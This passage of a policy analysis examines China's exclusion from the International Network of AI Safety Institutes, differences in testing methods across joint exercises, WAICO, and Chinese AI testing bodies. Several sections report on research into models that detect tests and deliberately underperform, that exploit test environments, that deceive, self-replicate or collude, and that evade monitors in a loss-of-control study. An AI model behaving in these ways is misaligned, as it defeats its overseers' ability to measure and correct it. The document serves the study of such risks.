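A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack covers very little of this. African governments could want more influence over AI and still see little reason to join a network that specialises in such tests. They may also lack the means to use its work. Africa has about 260 data centres, compared with more than 4,400 in the US, according to figures cited by Cai and Guan.

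Cai and Guan argue that developing countries need the ability to evaluate models, regulate what governments buy and build their own datasets, and that adding them to a list of signatories is comparatively easy. They recommend, among other things, an international fund for building capacity and an arrangement under which regions accept one another's testing tools. They were writing from a university in WAICO's host city, in a report published for the conference where the organisation was launched. Their argument is a useful caution against counting signatures, and it applies equally to Kenya's seat in the Network and Cameroon's in WAICO.

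There is still little direct evidence of how these governments view the Network. The ASEAN and African Union complaints concern AI governance as a whole, and the Cambridge study's documents end in 2024, only weeks after the Network first met. The lack of any mention of the Network in those texts is therefore weak evidence of what governments think now. Public opinion would probably not be much help either, since few people anywhere will have heard of the Network.

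A survey of regulators in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America would be more useful. Researchers could ask them whether they have read the Network's guide, whether they would use it, and whether China's absence affects their answer. Officials in Nairobi would be good people to ask first.

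## Does leaving China out split the standards for testing AI?

The Network's members set it up partly to stop testing standards from splitting. In *Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting*, Swift (2024) reported that avoiding a "patchwork" of national regimes was a key theme in San Francisco. Critics say that leaving China out makes a split more likely. But Chinese standards would differ in some ways from other members' even if China joined, because its laws and political aims are different, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from its absence.

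### Four places where standards can diverge

Suppose two governments each want to know whether a model is too dangerous to release. They can differ over:

1. Which risks to test. One government might test whether the model helps with cyberattacks, and the other whether it produces content that its law bans.
2. Which test items to use. Both might test for cyberattacks, but one with student exercises and the other with professional-level tasks.
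3. How to elicit and score the model's performance. They might use different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts, or mark the answers differently.
4. Which result counts as too dangerous. One might draw the line at 40% of tasks and the other at 80%.

Disagreements about risks and danger thresholds are mostly political, and testers can't settle them by comparing their methods and results. Differences in elicitation and scoring are more technical and often accidental. The Network's three joint testing exercises provide the best public evidence on how much these differences matter.

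### How much does method change the result?

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Even so, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the British one and 96.4% in the American one, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams compared code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's output and used different rules to extract its answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

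The same institutes gave the model a reading-comprehension test, and this time their scores differed because of deliberate choices. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, and got 82.7%. The Singaporean and British teams used basic instructions and got 77.5% and 73.3%. Debugging could not have closed this gap, because nobody had made a mistake. The teams would have had to agree whether to measure the model's best performance or something closer to its ordinary performance.

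A gap this large could change a regulator's decision. If a test of dangerous skills produced the same three scores and the regulator had set a limit of 80%, the model would be over the limit with the American team's setup and under it with the other two.

Marking causes further differences. In the second exercise, in early 2025, the Network tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. Its members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another language model marked the answers, and people then checked its marks. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the human and automatic marks differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin.

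The most common reason was that a model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. One prompt, for instance, was about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model recommended getting legal advice but also explained what kind of hair would work. The automatic marker accepted this answer, but the human marker did not.

Disagreement was more common in the third exercise, in July 2025, which tested AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one automatic marker disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. The automatic markers were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. A regulator that relied on automatic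 marking could easily reach a different verdict from one that used human reviewers.

Results also vary with the language of the test. The larger model behaved safely in 57.1% of the English tasks but only 47.4% of the Farsi ones. Even the Farsi figure may overstate its safety. Canadian reviewers noticed that agents often left harmful tasks half-finished in Farsi because they couldn't use the tools, and the reviewers expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

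But some choices of method had little effect. In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, testers gave two other models 119 hacking tasks from two public benchmarks (fixed sets of test items) and varied the prompts, tools, computing allowance and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference, and doubling the computing allowance produced almost no extra successes.

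The choice of benchmark mattered most, since both models performed far worse on one than on the other. A higher temperature reduced one model's success rate, but Seah and colleagues contradict themselves on which model it was. They also warn that their results may not apply to more capable models, which might make better use of a larger allowance. For weaker models, at least, two governments that want comparable results should agree on the test items before discussing prompts.

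### A hypothetical case: one model, two verdicts

The numbers in this example are invented. Testing authorities in Arcadia and Ruritania give the same model the same 100 cyberattack tasks. Under both authorities' rules, a model that solves 60% or more is too dangerous to release.

Arcadia uses a plain prompt and gives the model one attempt at each task. The model has a 40% chance of solving each one, so it scores about 40%, and Arcadia approves it.

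Ruritania spends a week improving the prompt, which raises the model's chance of success to 50% per attempt. It also gives the model two attempts at each task and counts the task as solved if either succeeds. The model has a 25% chance of failing both attempts (0.5 × 0.5), so it scores about 75%, and Ruritania bans it.

In general, if the chance of success on each attempt is p and the model gets k attempts, then:

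expected score = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This gives four possible results:

| | One attempt | Two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt (p = 0.4)** | 40% | 64% |
| **Improved prompt (p = 0.5)** | 50% | 75% |

The second attempt would have been enough to reverse Arcadia's verdict, even with the plain prompt. The better prompt alone would not.

The formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that each attempt is independent. Real benchmarks include tasks that a model always solves or never solves, and extra attempts make no difference to those. But on the easier of the two hacking benchmarks, Seah and colleagues found that one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of tasks, and the other model did so for 57%.

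Neither authority in the example made a mistake. Arcadia measured what a casual user would get from the model, while Ruritania measured what a persistent attacker would get. Their 60% limits are therefore different rules despite using the same number, so a shared threshold is of little use unless the countries also share a testing method.

### What would mutual recognition require?

Before one country can accept another's test results without repeating the tests, it has to know that the other country tested the same model. But companies that host a model may compress it or limit how much text it can read, which can change what it is able to do. The July 2026 guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends recording the model's version and provider.

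Ruritania would also need Arcadia's prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing allowance and marking rules. Full logs would be better still, because other authorities can recalculate a score from them. For example, Arcadia could count only the first attempts in Ruritania's logs and work out that the model would have scored about 50%. Seah and colleagues similarly used logs from tests with large computing allowances to estimate the results with smaller ones. The reverse is much harder, because Ruritania can't tell from Arcadia's single attempts how often a second one would have worked. An authority that wants others to be able to use its results should therefore allow many attempts and a large amount of computing, and keep full logs.

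The authorities wouldn't need to agree on a threshold. Ruritania could accept Arcadia's measurements and still apply its own limit, much as two countries can trust each other's speed cameras and have different speed limits.

But they would need to trust each other's testers. They could begin by testing the same public model and checking that their scores matched, then repeat a sample of each other's tests every year. Each would want to know that the other's government or AI companies couldn't suppress a bad result. They would also need a secure way to exchange test items too dangerous to publish, and a right to stop accepting each other's results if the scores stopped matching.

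The Network is far from mutual recognition, even among its own members. It advises testers to keep most of the necessary records, but no member has to accept another's results. In the 2024 pilot, experts from three friendly governments met weekly and shared their code before their maths scores matched, even though the model and the test were both public. China's absence isn't splitting a system of mutual recognition, because none exists yet, but it could make a global one harder to build later.

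### The Network's guide and the Chinese texts

The Network's guide covers automated tests of what models can do. It tells testers to define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, and to check whether the benchmark is still hard enough to tell the best models apart and whether its questions could have been in the model's training data.

The guide also addresses the common mistake of refining prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. The Network suggests exploring with two to five questions, refining the prompts on 70–80% of the questions, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the end. These are rules of thumb, and the percentages matter less for very large benchmarks.

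The guide asks testers to score every model by the same criteria, but lets them use different prompts for different models when they want to find each model's best performance. It also lets testers choose the number of attempts, and says they should document their choice. Two countries could therefore both follow the guide and reach opposite verdicts.

China has no single equivalent. One committee has written GB/T 45288, a series of voluntary national standards for large models, and the second part sets out metrics and methods for testing the models. China's electronics standards institute, CESI, describes the series as the country's first national framework for evaluating large models. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), CESI says the series is meant to ensure that the models' performance, safety and service comply with the law. Siemens was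 the only foreign company to help develop the first two parts.

A separate cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, produces the national AI Safety Governance Framework. It published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Framework isn't binding, but in an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng argued that regulators can judge companies against it.

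The Framework is about managing risks and the Network's guide is about measuring capabilities, so only some of their contents are comparable:

| | The Network's guide | Chinese Framework and standards |
|---|---|---|
| **Main purpose** | Reliable measurement of capabilities | Managing AI risks, and checking that models comply with the law |
| **Legal force** | Voluntary | Voluntary, but regulators may use the Framework as a yardstick |
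| **Which risks to test** | Left to the tester | A long official list of risks, including cyberattacks, agents, robots and illegal content |
| **Models that notice they are being tested** | Testers should report it and discuss its effect on the results | Listed as a risk to the validity of tests |
| **Models that cheat on tests** | Isolate the test, restrict internet access and search the logs | Listed as a risk, with cases of models breaking into real systems |
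| **How dangerous is too dangerous** | Not covered | Risks graded by use, level of intelligence and scale |

The two sides are closest on how tests can go wrong. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that recognise a test and deliberately do worse, and models that exploit flaws in the test environment to raise their scores. The Network warns testers about both problems. Chinese and Western specialists evidently came to share these concerns without belonging to the same group. They also overlap on some of the gravest risks. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the 2025 version of the Framework added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

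The standards differ most over political content. The Carnegie Endowment calls the Chinese Communist Party's focus on the risks of what AI says "unwavering". TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) includes instructions on how models should answer questions about China's political system and history. A later Chinese safety standard, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A chatbot could fail a Chinese safety test for accurately describing the 1989 Tiananmen protests, even if the same answer helped it do well on a British truthfulness test.

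TC260's list of safety risks also includes the use of export controls by "certain countries" to cut off supplies of chips and software. That may be a real problem for Chinese developers, but nobody could find it by testing a model.

Danger grades are harder to compare, because the Network has none. The 2025 Framework had five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0 keeps the same three grading criteria. One of them is how people use the system, so the same model could receive one grade in a hospital and another in a toy. Such grades are hard to match to a single score for the model, whichever country's testers produce it.

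### What limits the divergence?

China and the Network's members already work on standards together in JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. SESEC reports that more than 100 Chinese experts take part, and that some of them lead the subcommittee's working groups on data and on computational methods. Chinese experts have led work on six of its published standards and are leading work on five more. One of the six covers how to assess a system that sorts things into categories, such as a spam filter, and Chinese experts are leading the next version. They are also leading the subcommittee's guidance on the risks of generative AI.

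Much testing material is also public, which can apparently make up for some countries' absence. For its exercise on agents, the Network took about a fifth of the fraud and data-leak tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, written by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, even though China had no seat. In the cybersecurity part, testers used the American institute's published version of one benchmark, although the United States was not among the listed participants.

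Testing software spreads in the same way. The British institute gives away Inspect, a program for running tests and recording the results, and Shanghai AI Lab, a leading Chinese research institute, has used it in its own work. A shared program makes it easier for outsiders to check and repeat a test, but it doesn't guarantee matching results. Arcadia and Ruritania could both have used Inspect and still got different results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that in the Network's second exercise, a common tool saved time when members had also agreed on their prompts beforehand.

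Public material is least helpful for the most dangerous tests. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute advises sharing as much as possible but withholding items such as test data on biological weapons and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Chinese testers therefore can't learn these methods from published papers. They might not learn them by joining the Network either, since its members keep some methods from each other.

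### How much of the difference comes from China's absence?

One way to separate the causes is to ask which differences would remain if China joined the Network tomorrow.

The rules on political content would remain even if China joined the Network. They come from Chinese law and censorship, and exclusion can't have caused them, because TC260 published the requirements in February 2024, almost nine months before the Network launched that November.

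China would probably still want its own testing methods if it had a seat in the Network. Yang Lei of CESI told a standards meeting in December 2025 that China had relied on foreign chips, models and testing methods, and was moving to a "closed-loop" system in which it would develop all of them itself. American export controls give China a strong reason to want this independence, and joining the Network would not change them.

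The strongest evidence comes from JTC 1/SC 42, where China has a seat and a leading role. At the same meeting, Chinese experts discussed a national standard on the risks of generative AI. Its main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, had also worked on the international document on the same subject. They planned to borrow its structure but expected to change too much of the technical content for the Chinese standard to count as an adoption of the international one. Many of the other experts wanted to publish the Chinese version first, to gain an early advantage. If China departs this far from a document its own experts are leading, a seat in the Network would be unlikely to bring its national standards into line.

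Differences in law also affect tests inside the Network. Canadian reviewers in the second exercise found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violation, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. The members could work together under different laws as long as they noticed which test items depended on the law and replaced them or marked them differently.

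China's absence probably matters most for accidental differences between testers. Before the American, British and Singaporean teams compared code in 2024, the maths scores they measured were up to 6.5 percentage points apart. Afterwards the largest gap was 1.6 points. Chinese testers don't take part in these exercises, so nobody has checked their results against the Network's in the same way. They can read the published reports, but they can't find bugs in their own code by doing so.

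This benefit is modest, and it doesn't depend on full membership, since two institutes could compare results on a public model by themselves. Outsiders also can't tell how large the accidental differences in scores are, because no Network institute appears to have published a joint test with a Chinese one.

The answer may be different for AI agents, because both sides are still writing standards for them. The Network has chosen agents as the main subject of its next guidance. TC260 added an appendix to the latest Framework on managing the risks of agents, and another Chinese committee is drafting nine technical documents, mostly about how agents identify themselves and connect to one another. According to SESEC, experts at the December meeting said these documents might later become national standards, and some could be mandatory. Both sides would find it much easier to agree on what to record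 in an agent's logs before companies build products around two different formats. TC260 names WAICO as a place to align technical standards internationally, but WAICO is not yet operating.

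## Does keeping China out lead it to build rival bodies?

Critics of the Network also predict that China will build a rival if it is left outside. China is outside the Network and now has its own AI organisation, WAICO, but this is weak evidence for the prediction because China also founds organisations in fields where it already belongs to the existing ones. Judging whether exclusion led to WAICO also requires knowing when China planned it and whether it does the same job as the Network.

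### Two ways to challenge an existing body

According to Morse and Keohane's *Contested multilateralism* (2014), states that are unhappy with an international institution and can't change it from within often challenge it through another institution with different rules, rather than give up on cooperation.

They can do this by moving the issue to an existing body, a tactic Morse and Keohane call regime shifting. In the 1980s, rich countries wanted stronger patent protection but kept losing the argument at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where every country has one vote. They took the subject to the world trade talks, where they had more leverage, and got the agreement they wanted in 1994.

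The other path, "competitive regime creation", is to create a new body. Germany thought the International Energy Agency focused too much on fossil fuels, so it led the founding of a separate agency for renewable energy. Seventy-five states signed up in January 2009, despite American resistance. Four years later the new agency had well over 100 signatories, including the US, and the older agency had become more positive about renewables.

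Either path requires a realistic alternative to the existing body. Even when one exists, the existing body will normally adapt to keep its authority. A challenge becomes likely when that body's members don't believe the threat, or when some of them block it from adapting.

In AI testing, China would be regime shifting if it took the subject to a forum where it already has influence, such as the UN or ISO and IEC, and promoted rules there that weakened the Network's. Competitive regime creation would mean founding a body whose members or voting rules suited China, and whose testing practices conflicted with the Network's or significantly modified them. A new body whose practices did neither would not meet Morse and Keohane's definition.

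Morse and Keohane say they offer a way to describe these challenges, not a theory of what causes them. They also chose cases where a challenge took place, so their examples can't show how often excluded states do nothing.

In one of their cases, China responded differently to an American-led group. In 2003, the US and ten partners set up the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement for stopping ships that carry weapons of mass destruction. China questioned its legitimacy and stayed out. When the US sought support from the UN Security Council in 2004, China insisted on removing every reference to "interdictions" from the resolution. China had less need of a rival body because it had a veto in the Security Council, but it has no veto over the Network's methods.

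### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) is the usual example of a rival body that the West led China to build. In December 2010, the governors of the International Monetary Fund agreed to raise China's share of the votes from about 3.8% to about 6.1%. The change needed 85% of the votes, and the US held almost 17%, so it could not take effect until Congress approved it, which took five years.

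Xi Jinping proposed the AIIB in October 2013, in the middle of that delay. A year later, twenty-one Asian countries signed a memorandum to create it. The American government doubted that the bank would meet existing standards on governance and the environment, and lobbied its allies to stay away. But Britain announced on 12 March 2015 that it would join, and France, Germany and Italy followed within a week. Australia and South Korea also joined, bringing the founding members to 57, but the US and Japan stayed out.

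Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, blamed Congress for pushing China into founding the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The timing is consistent with this, but China already belonged to the IMF, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, so it had not been excluded. It complained that it had too few votes, especially in the Asian Development Bank, where it had about 5.5% and Japan and the US had about 13% each.

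China had other reasons to want a bank. It had almost $4 trillion in foreign reserves and a construction industry looking for work abroad, and the Asian Development Bank had estimated that Asia needed about $8 trillion of infrastructure between 2010 and 2020. The IMF lends to governments in financial crises, so it would not have funded this infrastructure even if China had held more votes. The AIIB opened on 16 January 2016, ten days before the IMF reform took effect. It already had $100 billion of promised capital, and it kept operating after the reform.

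The stalled IMF reform probably helped China recruit members for the bank and justify creating it. It is much less likely that a prompt vote in Congress would have prevented the bank, because 6% of the votes in the IMF is a poor substitute for about 26% of the votes in the bank and the power to block its major decisions.

The AIIB became more of a partner than a competitor to the older development banks. It signed a co-financing agreement with the World Bank in April 2016. That June it approved its first four projects, worth $509 million, and co-financed three of them with older development banks. Projects it financed with the World Bank followed the World Bank's rules on procurement and environmental protection. China gained influence and prestige, while the older banks kept their role.

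### The Tiangong space station

In April 2011, Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless a law specifically authorised it. The ban, known as the Wolf Amendment, came from Congressman Frank Wolf, who was worried about espionage and human rights. Congress has renewed it in modified form every year since. China launched a small test laboratory, Tiangong-1, five months after the ban. It launched the first module of a permanent space station in April 2021 and the third in October 2022.

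China planned its space station long before the Wolf Amendment, so this is not a simple case of exclusion producing a rival. China approved its human spaceflight programme, with a space station as the final stage, in September 1992, more than five years before the partners in the International Space Station (ISS) signed their agreement. The Chinese leadership approved the permanent station itself in 2010. Tiangong-1 launched five months after the Wolf Amendment, too soon to have been designed and built in response.

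Exclusion may still have mattered, because it began before the Wolf Amendment of 2011. In October 2007, Li Xueyong, a vice minister of science and technology, said China hoped to join the ISS, but American opposition made that impossible. As a partner, China might have delayed its own station or built a smaller one. The Wolf Amendment made either choice even less likely, and Chinese engineers had to master docking, life support and long stays in orbit without NASA's help.

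Tiangong competes with the ISS for prestige and partners but has not taken over its work. Tiangong has roughly a sixth of the ISS's mass and usually a crew of three. In 2019, China and the UN's space office selected nine experiments for it, involving institutions from 17 countries, and in 2025 China agreed to train Pakistani astronauts to visit. The European Space Agency trained with Chinese astronauts for a time but said in 2023 that it had no plans to send its own to Tiangong. The two stations run separately and cooperate far less than the banks do.

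Tiangong is a national facility that takes guests, not a multilateral institution, so it doesn't fit Morse and Keohane's definition. It is better evidence of how exclusion affects a country's technical abilities than of how it affects international rules.

### China's plan for AI came before the Network

China's ambitions in AI governance predate the Network. DigiChina notes that the Chinese government declared in a 2017 plan that it would "actively participate in global governance of AI". Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and 13 months before the Network's first meeting. The UN document *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) shows that Beijing sent the text to the Secretary-General before its delegation left for Bletchley.

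Exclusion from the Network therefore can't explain why China wanted a leading role or a new institution. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2023, already supported talks on creating one. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative, Xinhua reported. As a guest, he was unlikely to call it retaliation, but the documents support his description.

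The dates don't rule out exclusion in a broader sense as a cause. Morse and Keohane note that states may act because they expect an institution to disappoint them, even before it does. Rich democracies had founded the Global Partnership on AI without China in 2020, and the G7 had started its own process on advanced AI without China in May 2023. The US had restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. The Initiative's complaint about "exclusive groups" in October 2023 shows that Beijing already had exclusion in mind.

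### Did exclusion change the plan later?

One part of China's plan did change after the Network began. In 2023, China wanted talks about an institution "within the United Nations framework". The Network's founders then left China out, first in Seoul and then in San Francisco. In July 2025, China proposed an independent organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

Morse and Keohane observe that states sometimes try an existing forum first and create a new one if it disappoints them. China worked through the UN in 2024, but it had little reason to be disappointed, since the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity by consensus. WAICO seems to have been an addition to a successful UN campaign.

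Chinese officials have not blamed the Network. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, gave the official reasons on the day of the proposal: sharing the economic benefits of AI, helping developing countries catch up, and coordinating rules and technical standards. He complained of "unilateralism, hegemonism and protectionism" but did not mention the Network, safety institutes or joint testing. A government that wanted to recruit developing countries had a strong incentive to complain about a closed Western group, though diplomats don't always give their real reasons and admitting to a snub would have been awkward.

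When Chinese commentators do mention exclusion, they are usually not talking about the Network. China Daily was complaining about the treatment of developing countries when it wrote in August 2025 that the action plan suited BRICS and Global South countries that others had "excluded from global rule-setting in the past". A Chinese research institute cited in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts WAICO with an American approach built on export controls, technology blocs and "exclusive small-multilateral mechanisms". The last phrase could cover the Network, but missing a joint exercise on school maths problems harms Chinese companies far less than the chip controls do.

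The clearest Chinese response to the Network was the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer and colleagues describe how the creation of the British and American institutes encouraged a group of well-connected Chinese experts to seek a Chinese counterpart. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit. The association itself launched in February 2025 at a summit in Paris, with a website only in English. Its founding proposals put the UN at the centre of talks on AI risk but gave the world's safety institutes an active part in sharing good practice.

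The association is English-only, which suggests it was meant to talk to foreign institutes rather than lead a rival bloc of developing countries. The Network was the obvious place for those talks. Here, exclusion or the risk of it seems to have led China to build a body like those of the Network's members in the hope of working with them.

China may have turned to WAICO when the association failed to win it a seat. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO five months after the association launched in Paris. However, no known document connects the two events. Scholars, many of them at Tsinghua University, pushed for the association, while the premier and the Foreign Ministry presented WAICO. Their purposes also differ, since the association concentrates on severe risks from advanced AI and WAICO on access to the technology.

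There are several other explanations for the timing. Basu emphasises that Washington was withdrawing from international work on technology rules, which left China an opening. Some of the evidence, such as the US leaving two digital-policy groups at the start of 2026, comes too late to explain the proposal. But US Vice President JD Vance had already dismissed safety concerns in Paris in February 2025. Under this explanation, China was responding to American withdrawal rather than to being shut out.

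China also had more to offer by 2025. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's diplomacy would gain little support without models that people abroad want to use. Alibaba's Qwen models have had nearly a billion downloads. Now that its models are popular and cheap, China has much more to gain from an organisation that matches poor countries with AI suppliers than it would have had in 2023. Ma was open about this motive too, saying China hoped to use its "first mover advantage", especially Shanghai's.

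China has also been founding organisations fairly often. In May 2025, China and 32 other states signed a convention creating the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, although China already belonged to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. SESEC describes WAICO as following another new body, the World Data Organization. If China founds organisations whether or not it has a seat in existing ones, exclusion is a weak explanation for any one of them.

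There is little evidence that exclusion sped WAICO up, either. It went from proposal to signing in just under 12 months, compared with about 20 months for the AIIB, but a treaty about cooperation is quicker to negotiate than one that divides up $100 billion of shares. Xi was already promoting WAICO to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, a month before the US launched Pax Silica, its coalition on AI supply chains. That launch may have added urgency.

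Guey and colleagues think WAICO could be an example of competitive regime creation. It doesn't yet qualify when compared with the Network alone, because it has published no testing rules that could conflict with the Network's guidance, and Kenya apparently belongs to both. WAICO is a stronger challenger to the wider set of Western-led AI bodies, because states can discuss AI there without first endorsing those bodies' values.

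China would therefore probably have founded something like WAICO even with a seat in the Network. Years of exclusion from chips and from rich countries' AI groups gave China a better case to put to other governments, and may have made an independent organisation more attractive than a UN one. Exclusion from the Network itself probably added little. A Chinese planning document from early 2025 that cited the Network would be a good reason to revise this estimate, but none has become public.

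### What a bank and a space station can tell us about testing

The two older cases are useful mainly as a warning about timing. In both, an American decision came shortly before a Chinese institution or launch, and in both China had strong reasons of its own. They are less useful for predicting what a Chinese testing body would do, because banks, space stations and tests need different things from outsiders:

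| | Development bank | Space station | Testing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardest thing to obtain** | Capital | Engineering experience | Trust in the results |
| **What China can do alone** | Lend its own money | Build and run the station | Test models, but not make others accept the scores |
| **What a second one adds** | More money for projects | More room for experiments | A useful check, or a conflicting verdict |

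Duplication is riskier in testing than in lending, unless the testers use comparable methods. A village in Indonesia benefits from new drains whichever bank pays for them, but a regulator who receives two scores for the same model has to decide which to believe. The AIIB's early projects offer a rough precedent for cooperation, since two institutions with different owners worked under one agreed set of rules.

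The space case is closer to testing in that Congress feared cooperation would help China's military, much as safety institutes worry that sharing elicitation methods would help a rival's developers. But China took three decades to get from an approved programme to a finished space station, whereas Chinese laboratories already have the skilled people, computing power and model access they need to test Chinese models. Keeping China out of the Network can protect particular secrets, but it can't stop China from testing.

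The AIIB also became easier to work with partly because Britain, Germany and Australia joined it. They brought experience of running development banks, and their membership helped the AIIB win top credit ratings in 2017. No G7 country has signed the WAICO agreement. America's closest allies joined the AIIB in 2015 despite American pressure, but they have stayed out of WAICO and so have no vote on what it does about testing.

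## Could Chinese-led institutions run a credible rival testing regime?

China could easily start an international testing body, but to be credible it would need skilled testers, access to the models, independence from the companies and governments behind those models, and governments outside China willing to rely on its results. China already has skilled testers, and they can access most of the models that developing countries are likely to use. They are weaker on independence, and no foreign government appears to rely on their results yet.

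### Who tests AI models in China

The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, would be an obvious body to lead a rival testing regime. It is a coalition rather than an agency, and its Chinese name means "network". The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists eight founding institutions, including Tsinghua University (the hub), Peking University, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two bodies under the industry ministry.

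Singer and colleagues think this structure saved the government from choosing between competing institutions. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations. When Singer and colleagues studied the association in 2025, it had no testing function of its own and left that work to its members. They called its exact relationship with the government unclear, but AI Frontiers reports that an official from China's state planning agency has since confirmed that the government backs it.

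The association has shown more interest in testing since then. On 18 July 2026, two days after the WAICO signing, it held a closed workshop on evaluation and standards in Shanghai for more than 70 people. Andrew Yao presented Tsinghua's latest work on safety benchmarks and automated testing, and the association promised to continue its research on evaluation. But no test results have appeared under its own name.

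Other state bodies are also moving into testing. Beijing opened a centre for testing data and AI security in March 2026, according to the city government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026). In May, China's national computer emergency team announced a programme to test AI cybersecurity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). The internet regulator is among the agencies guiding the programme.

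### What Chinese testers have found

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, has done the broadest published work on severe risks. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models for seven risks: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication (a model copying itself to other machines) and collusion between AI agents.

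The lab sorted the models into green, yellow and red zones for every risk except collusion. Green-zone models are safe enough for ordinary release with monitoring, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, and developers should suspend the release or development of red-zone models. No model reached the red zone. All were in the green zone for hacking and uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for manipulation because they were good at changing people's opinions. The lab could not rule out that most also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

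These zones go further than the Network's guide, which sets no danger thresholds. But the lab only proposed them and cannot force a company to act on them.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the lab's work on five of the risks with 13 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They found that further training on data containing as little as 1–5% flawed material could make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects. They also developed a training method that made models harder to manipulate, cutting the shift in their opinions by up to 62%.

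In the hacking tests, models solved easy and medium puzzles quickly but failed those that required long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. This result is out of date because it covers models available in January 2026. By October, Beijing was worried about the hacking abilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

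The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry, runs tests that are closer to product certification. In July 2025 it published safety results for 15 models used for coding, all from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", as Jeffrey Ding explains in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates. These tests cover AI smartphones and agents as well as coding models.

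One of the most ambitious Chinese tests concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acts beyond effective human control and people cannot easily regain it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, gave 13 models a series of 29 tasks. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua or the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. They scored each model on how far its motives depart from what people intend (M), its capability to do harm (C) and its ability to evade monitoring (E), and then multiplied the scores:

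loss-of-control score = M × C × E

Because the scores are multiplied, one low score keeps the total low. In an invented example, a model that scores 0.9 for capability but 0.2 each for motive and evasion gets 0.036. A less capable model that scores 0.5 on all three gets 0.125, so it counts as the greater risk.

Huang and colleagues then ran 400 simulated cases to see how often each model completed a harmful goal without a monitor noticing. The models' average failure rates had a correlation of 0.84 with their scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only 13 models and the researchers had built the simulated cases from the same three factors as the score, so some agreement was likely. When they compared scores and failures scenario by scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57.

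| Tester | Date | Subject | Models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab | July 2025 | Seven severe risks | 18 | 9 |
| CAICT | July 2025 | Safety of coding models | 15 | 0 |
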